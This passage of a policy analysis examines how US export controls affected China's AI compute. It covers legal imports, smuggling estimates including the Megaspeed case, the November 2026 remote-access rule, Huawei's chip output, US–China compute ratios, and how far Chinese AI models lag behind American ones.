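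The conditions in the January rule show more clearly what officials wanted. BIS wrote that they were meant to ensure the computing capabilities of the buyer's country "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". American customers had priority, and China could buy up to half as many chips as American customers did. The chip was also no longer Nvidia's best. This approach resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

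Licensing H20 and H200 sales to China is coherent as a way to compete, but it does little to protect against dangers that appear at a fixed level of capability. Chinese developers badly wanted these chips, so the US government could have asked them in return to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities or to secure the weights against theft. Instead, it asked for a share of the revenue and assurances about who would use the chips.

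## How much computing power did the controls deny China?

At the end of 2025, China probably had AI chips with as much computing power as about 1.9 million Nvidia H100s, and the United States had about eight times as much. Roughly a third of China's total had arrived in breach of the controls. Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many. Without the controls, China's own stock would probably have been at least a quarter larger, and perhaps more than twice as large.

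These totals combine very different chips, so researchers convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both use this method. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. The measure ignores memory, which is the H20's strong point, so it understates how well China can run finished models.

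### Legal imports

Lawful purchases are the easiest to count, because sellers report their revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the American ban in April 2025. Those nearly 1.5 million chips add up to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

In two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s had originally cost about $25,000 each. At that price, $18 billion would have bought 720,000 of them, which together would have had more than three times the arithmetic speed of the H20s. So the controls greatly reduced the computing power that Chinese companies could buy legally, even when they spent freely.

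Few advanced chips reached China legally in 2026. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s. But Beijing kept most of them out.

Epoch AI says that publicly alleged smuggling amounts to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. Legal imports and domestic production therefore came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

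### Diverted chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about as much compute as xAI, the American developer of Grok, had at the time.

Epoch AI started with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through another company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages imply that most of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI relied on journalism for the second case, which concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

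Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling nobody had noticed. It assumed that investigators and reporters had found about 25% of it, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The estimated total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%, so the result depends heavily on this assumption. Epoch AI based the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

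Epoch AI made a second estimate based on sales in China. Reporters in 2024 had found between 70 and 100 sellers offering banned chips. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own purchases. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

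The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it seems. Both ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each, which treats their errors as unrelated and so narrows the final range. Its estimate of 169,000 chips for 2024 is also close to the 140,000 that the think tank CNAS (2025) had published, but the two figures are not fully independent because Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from that work.

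### What the customs records add

Customs records provide more independent evidence. A September 2026 study, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises, found that China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China.

Smuggling would tend to produce a gap in this direction. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while an exporter in Malaysia may have good reason to hide them from Malaysian officials. In the Supermicro case, buyers paid $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $18,000 each. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers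 may have contained no AI chips.

A larger figure spread widely in November 2026. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that "more than 1.5GW" of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They took the figure from the firm's Accelerator Model, a commercial database that they say tracks every AI chip's production and destination. Outsiders cannot easily check the database.

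A gigawatt is a measure of electrical power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply

1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.25 kW ≈ 1.2 million H100s.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the figure to as many as 1.5 million GPUs. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a stock made up mostly of Blackwells would have more computing power than 1.2 million H100s. SemiAnalysis gave no end date for its estimate, which may include most of 2026, while Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but SemiAnalysis's does little to confirm Epoch AI's.

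In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman published some of the firm's trade data in *No Red Flags* (2026). The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. They explain that China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan. This difference explains the gap, so the gap doesn't show that anyone broke the law.

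Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost, which suggests that they contained AI chips. Nanos and his colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 610,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2025. Smuggling may therefore have grown, though not all of this trade went directly to China and some of it may have been lawful.

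### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and ran data centres in Malaysia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 were mostly Blackwells and would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Some of these could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not visited, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

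Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier. Nvidia also says it never received a formal notice that it needed a licence to supply Megaspeed. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, has told the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of all such notices since January 2025.

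Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Two House committees questioned him under oath on December 1, 2026. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang had agreed by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The committee's Republican majority described a smaller concession in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). By its account, Huang said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped. The majority was hostile to Huang, but The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways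 From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) also called him largely evasive.

Two days later, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He did not repeat his earlier statement that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed hadn't done so. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". All of this could be true even if every missing chip were in China, because these statements are about what Nvidia believed.

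Senators also asked Huang about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The relationship casts doubt on how independently Nvidia vetted Megaspeed as a customer.

On December 8 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that prosecutors charged three executives in all. No court has ruled on the charges.

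### Rented chips

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 analysis, says researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China buys and makes, but not of how much computing power it rents. The cloud companies that know the figure do not publish it or, as far as the author is aware, report it to the US government.

The amount of computing power Chinese customers rented could be large. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of that total, or nearly 16 million. If Chinese customers had rented 5% of those companies' share, they would have had another 780,000, more than the estimated number smuggled.

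Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, including for data centres outside China. The AI diffusion rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

A year later, on May 31, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. The guidance did not address renting.

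In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted that lawmakers were considering limits on remote access just as BIS was allowing H200 sales. It said Washington was sending "mixed signals".

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on renting on November 15, 2026, and, unusually, said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. According to Gioino, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently blamed Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

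Since November 19, sellers have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s,

or roughly 300 B200s. Running at 30% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need almost three years to train GPT-4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to run many models or train small ones, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model.

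To stop operators from avoiding the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings, BIS counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator also needs a licence if it buys chips for customers elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, and later wants to switch them to Chinese customers above the threshold.

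Data centres that already provided this much compute have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". This gives BIS leverage over operators that want to buy more American chips, but less over those that already have enough.

BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It covers physical shipments, so it also applies to data centres with no Chinese customers. American-owned buyers are exempt only if the exporter reports the transaction.

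Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power at unconnected sites, which suits inference better than training. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that, before the rule came out, Nvidia was already requiring its overseas cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for customers from outside China. After the rule came out, Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

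At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, the contracts would have covered about 240,000 H100s if they ran for three years, or about 140,000 if they ran for five. Some of the customers may not have been Chinese, and the total leaves out chips that Chinese companies were already renting.

A week before the rule, SemiAnalysis had argued that renting chips to Chinese developers had advantages for the United States, because American companies earned money and the government could monitor the developers and cut them off almost instantly. That is a good argument for renting over selling H200s, which keep working in China whatever Washington does later. But the government could hardly monitor customers whom cloud companies did not report, and cutting off a developer does not take back a model it has already trained and downloaded.

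### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year, almost twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the difference in compute is far greater:

880,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 23 million H100-equivalents ≈ 4%.

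Even at the extremes of its uncertainty, Epoch AI puts Huawei's share no higher than 6%.

One reason is that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has no extreme ultraviolet machines. So to print fine patterns, it must expose a layer several times with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits about 224 million.

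Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. Huawei has instead moved to smaller dies, probably so that more of them work. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. The Ascend 950 does half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

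High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit in 2026. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's output this year by the memory it uses:

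| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The memory controls took about two years to have their full effect because Huawei had time to stock up on memory. Huawei also used foreign factories, and many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. The November 2026 rule made it harder for factories to accept such orders from designers that BIS has not approved.

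Estimates of Chinese production differ widely. The Institute for Progress says a million H200-class chips would be about four times what China could make in 2026, which implies production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is more than three times that. The institute may have left out chips that depend on foreign memory, since Huawei's Ascend chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory account for only about 120,000 H100-equivalents of Epoch AI's total.

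Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Smuggling ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provided would raise that to only 11%. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire also argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia.

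Huawei's best option is to connect more chips. It plans to ship systems this year that link up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia links 72 in a rack. But data moving between distant parts of a system that large can be delayed, and Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

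The October 2022 controls only partly explain this weakness, because even before then the Dutch had blocked exports of extreme ultraviolet machines to China and Chinese manufacturers were behind.

### The ratio, with and without controls

According to Epoch AI's study of customs and production data, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

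The United States had an estimated 8.5 times as much AI computing power as China, even counting smuggled chips. It had about 16 million H100-equivalents, 72% of a total of 22 million. China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories and 660,000 from smuggling, or 1.9 million in all. Across Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, China's total runs from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, and the US lead from about 11 to 1 down to 6 to 1. Epoch AI also considers smuggling too small to change the balance much in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

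*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older comparison, found a smaller gap. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset of large AI clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. The dataset did not include every chip, so it deserves less weight, but it is a reason to extend the range to between 5 to 1 and 11 to 1.

The gap is probably widening in 2026. If the United States again receives 72% of Nvidia's output, it will add about 17 million H100-equivalents. China would add about 1.5 million, with 880,000 coming from Huawei and perhaps 600,000 from smuggling. That is one for every 11 added in the United States. Counting chips from other Chinese designers would narrow the gap somewhat, and counting those designed by Google and Amazon would widen it.

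Chinese companies reduced the American advantage by renting compute. If they rented 5% to 10% of the five largest owners' compute at the end of 2025, they could use 2.7 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents, and the American advantage was between about 4 to 1 and 6 to 1. If they rented very little, it stayed close to 8 to 1.

Estimating what China would have had without controls takes more guesswork. A cautious estimate adds only the extra computing power Chinese companies could have bought with the money they spent on H20s, about 500,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 2.4 million. But the companies would surely have spent more if better chips had been on sale. According to the Institute for Progress, even a Blackwell with 30% to 50% of its performance removed would have 12 to 17 times the computing power of an H20.

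For a high estimate, suppose China would have acquired 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 without the controls, nearly a quarter of the world total. At $18,000 to $25,000 each, they would have cost $90 billion to $125 billion. Such spending is conceivable, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $35 billion of weaker graphics cards in 2026. Spending probably wouldn't have gone much higher, because China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

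Nvidia could not have made unlimited numbers of chips, so extra sales to China would have left fewer for American buyers. Allowing for this gives the following ranges for the end of 2025:

| Chips in each country | China (million H100-equivalents) | United States (million H100-equivalents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With controls | 1.5 to 2.8 | 16 | 6 to 11 |
| Without controls | 2.4 to 5 | 13 to 15 | 2.5 to 6.5 |

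The second row leaves out how free trade would have affected Huawei, which could have bought better tools and memory but would have lost customers to Nvidia. Based on the midpoint of each range, the controls roughly doubled the American advantage in chips, from about 4:1 to about 8:1. Chinese companies recovered part of the difference by renting chips.

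## Did the controls slow Chinese AI models?

The controls probably slowed Chinese AI models, though by months rather than years. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, and a shortage of chips accounts for some of that lag. Chinese developers also have less money than American ones, and have partly compensated by training on American models' answers. The lag has stayed fairly steady, which makes it hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

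### How researchers measure the lead

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is a poor guide to the lead, because strong models soon get nearly everything right on an easy one, while weak models get almost nothing right on a hard one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and predicts that

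score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A larger slope means the benchmark separates models of similar capability more sharply. Epoch AI fits the capability, difficulty and slope values to all the scores it has, so it can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks.

Epoch AI found that, on this index, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag may have narrowed in 2026. Epoch AI found that from January the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

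Estimating the lag in months from scores takes some judgement. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. American developers had reached 150.0 in August 2025 with GPT-5 and 153.5 that November with Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 was five to eight months behind.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 seemed to be only two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy than the two-month figure because CAISI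 committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and developers had no access to some of them.

### Why popularity rankings show a smaller gap

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the American lead at only 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Leading models score about 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. At that distance, people would prefer the higher-rated model in

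1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

of comparisons. The percentage lead itself means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing a single vote.

People also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet GPT-5 mini scores more than four points lower on the Epoch index, about half the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. Most people ask chatbots for things that either model can do, so their votes often depend on tone, length and layout. A model can do well in such votes and still fail far more often on a long programming job.

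CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released this model in June 2026, and CAISI judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two months earlier:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 99% | 100% |
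| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 78% |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21% | 41% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the maths and science tests, so those tests can show only a small gap. Developers can also train models for a published benchmark, but CAISI has not published PortBench.

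The same problem affects other rankings. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The estimate seems to rely on LiveBench, a public set of tests, judging by ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Percentage gaps on such tests tend to close as the leading models get nearly every question right.

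### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reopened the argument about whether China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of the Epoch index. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which Chinese developers do well at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

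These figures measure how long ago American developers reached K3's level. Another measure is how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. scaling01 extended recent trends and expected them to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April 2026 launch. Anthropic's staff had been using that model since February, so comparisons of released models can understate the American lead.

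Chinese models have come closer in cybersecurity than in some other fields. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. In August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). However, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in a joint British and American test published by CAISI, which had measured Mythos Preview at 57%.

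In October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally that they were three to six months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. DeepSeek's estimate fits the harder tests better, and its researchers had little reason to exaggerate their lag in private.

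### How large a lag would fewer chips cause?

The growth rates of compute and efficiency give a rough idea of what the controls could have achieved. Fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute and threefold yearly gains in efficiency are together worth a fifteenfold increase in compute every year. Suppose a Chinese developer knows the same methods as an American one but has k times less compute. It will be behind by the time the frontier takes to advance by a factor of k:

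lag in months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(15)

If k is 10, the lag is about 10 months. The controls roughly doubled the American advantage in chips by the end of 2025, from about 4:1 to 8:1. A doubling adds the same amount whatever the starting ratio:

12 × ln(2) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 3 months.

If the frontier advances more slowly, by a factor of five a year, a doubling adds about five months. This calculation is crude because it uses national totals, although each developer has only its own chips, and assumes that Chinese engineers learn new methods immediately. But it suggests that the controls were never likely to put Chinese models years behind, because the industry moves so fast that even a large shortage of chips delays them by only months.

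### Signs that chips hold Chinese developers back

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026 people from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that their industry lacked the resources to rival OpenAI and Anthropic, and named the export controls as a constraint. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap might be widening. One analyst suggested that the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy better Nvidia chips. If so, they had a reason to exaggerate, but the lobbying would also suggest that they needed the chips.

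Chinese developers also lose time on the chips they do have. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese AI chips often use different software systems, so developers have to keep adapting their models.

The clearest evidence came after the remote-access rule of November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Moonshot had already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China had been decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

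Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. The new rule could push the release into 2027. The rule can't explain much of the original delay, because it took effect only on November 19. One source partly blamed American companies' measures to stop Chinese developers from copying their models' answers. All of this comes from anonymous insiders, and most of it is a forecast.

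The main rival explanation is a lack of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese developers, especially start-ups, lack compute because of the export controls and limited capital. Alibaba, one of the richest developers, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. But the prices Chinese buyers paid for unofficial H200 servers suggest money was not the only limit. Large companies such as Alibaba probably wanted more chips than they could get, while some start-ups could not have afforded many more.

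### Did scarcity make Chinese developers efficient?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute that o1 did, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Critics concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

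DeepSeek did find useful ways to save compute. One compresses the data that a model keeps in memory during a conversation. Another trains a model to reason by comparing several of its answers to the same question, which removes the need for a second model to judge them. A chip shortage can encourage this kind of work, because a developer with few chips gains a lot from a risky idea that saves compute, while one planning a very large training run has more to lose if the idea fails. DeepSeek also optimised its models for Nvidia's H20, according to Brookings' *Ball game’s over*.

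To show that scarcity produced the efficiency, though, one would have to find that developers with plenty of chips were less efficient. Training estimates and index scores from Epoch AI allow a rough test:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek (China) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
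| Qwen3-235B, updated | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 supports the critics. It scored much higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute, and came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth. At the usual rate of progress, the compute needed for a given score would have fallen by less than half in the five and a half months between GPT-5 and K2.5. Moonshot must therefore have saved a good deal more in other ways, unless Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute is far too high.

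But OpenAI, which had far more chips than any Chinese developer, trained gpt-oss-120b with about as much compute as the Chinese models, and it scored only slightly lower than most of them, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. So an American company could also train a small model efficiently when it wanted one, though OpenAI had stronger models of its own to learn from. CAISI found that Chinese models were at best modestly cheaper to run. DeepSeek V4 cost less than a similarly capable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

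A shortage of chips also makes it harder to find more efficient methods. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The largest advances, including the design behind modern language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. When DeepSeek publishes a method, American developers can apply it to ten times as many chips. The controls may have pushed Chinese engineers towards methods that need less compute, but a shortage of money would have done the same.

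### Distillation and talent

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They then need to run fewer experiments of their own because they benefit from some of the compute already used to develop the stronger model.

According to The News International, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models and linked them to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is a widely accepted technique and that the American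 accusations are political. Developers everywhere do use distillation on their own models. Its bearing on the effect of the controls depends on how much compute it saves.

Epoch AI's evidence suggests that the saving from distillation is severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the smaller model scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29%. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of distillation, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

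If distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of three, it shortens the lag by about five months under the earlier formula. DeepSeek's researchers reached a similar figure. They thought their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation entirely.

This dependence also limits how much a follower can gain from distillation. Developers can copy answers only from existing models they can access, and American companies can keep their best models private. To handle long tasks, a model also needs its own practice, which takes compute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason K3 did worse on the hardest cyber tasks than its general scores would suggest.

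Skilled researchers have also helped Chinese developers keep up, though China doesn't have a clear advantage in talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

### Why a steady gap is hard to interpret

A lag of about seven months could mean the controls work. Without them, Chinese companies would have bought more chips, and the lag might have shrunk to four months or disappeared. Epoch AI tentatively thinks the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has.

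The same lag could appear if the controls had no effect. Chinese developers may need half a year to see what works in America, reproduce it and train on the results. In that case the lag would depend on how quickly they copy, and extra chips would let them serve more customers without bringing their best model much closer to America's. The controls could also have slowed Chinese developers in one way but made them more efficient in another, leaving the lag unchanged.

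A comparison of the lag before and after October 2022 would test a rule that had barely begun to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips. They could buy the H800 for most of 2023, then used stockpiles, smuggled chips and foreign data centres. The comparison would also mix the rule's effects with those of ChatGPT, which led companies in both countries to spend far more on AI.

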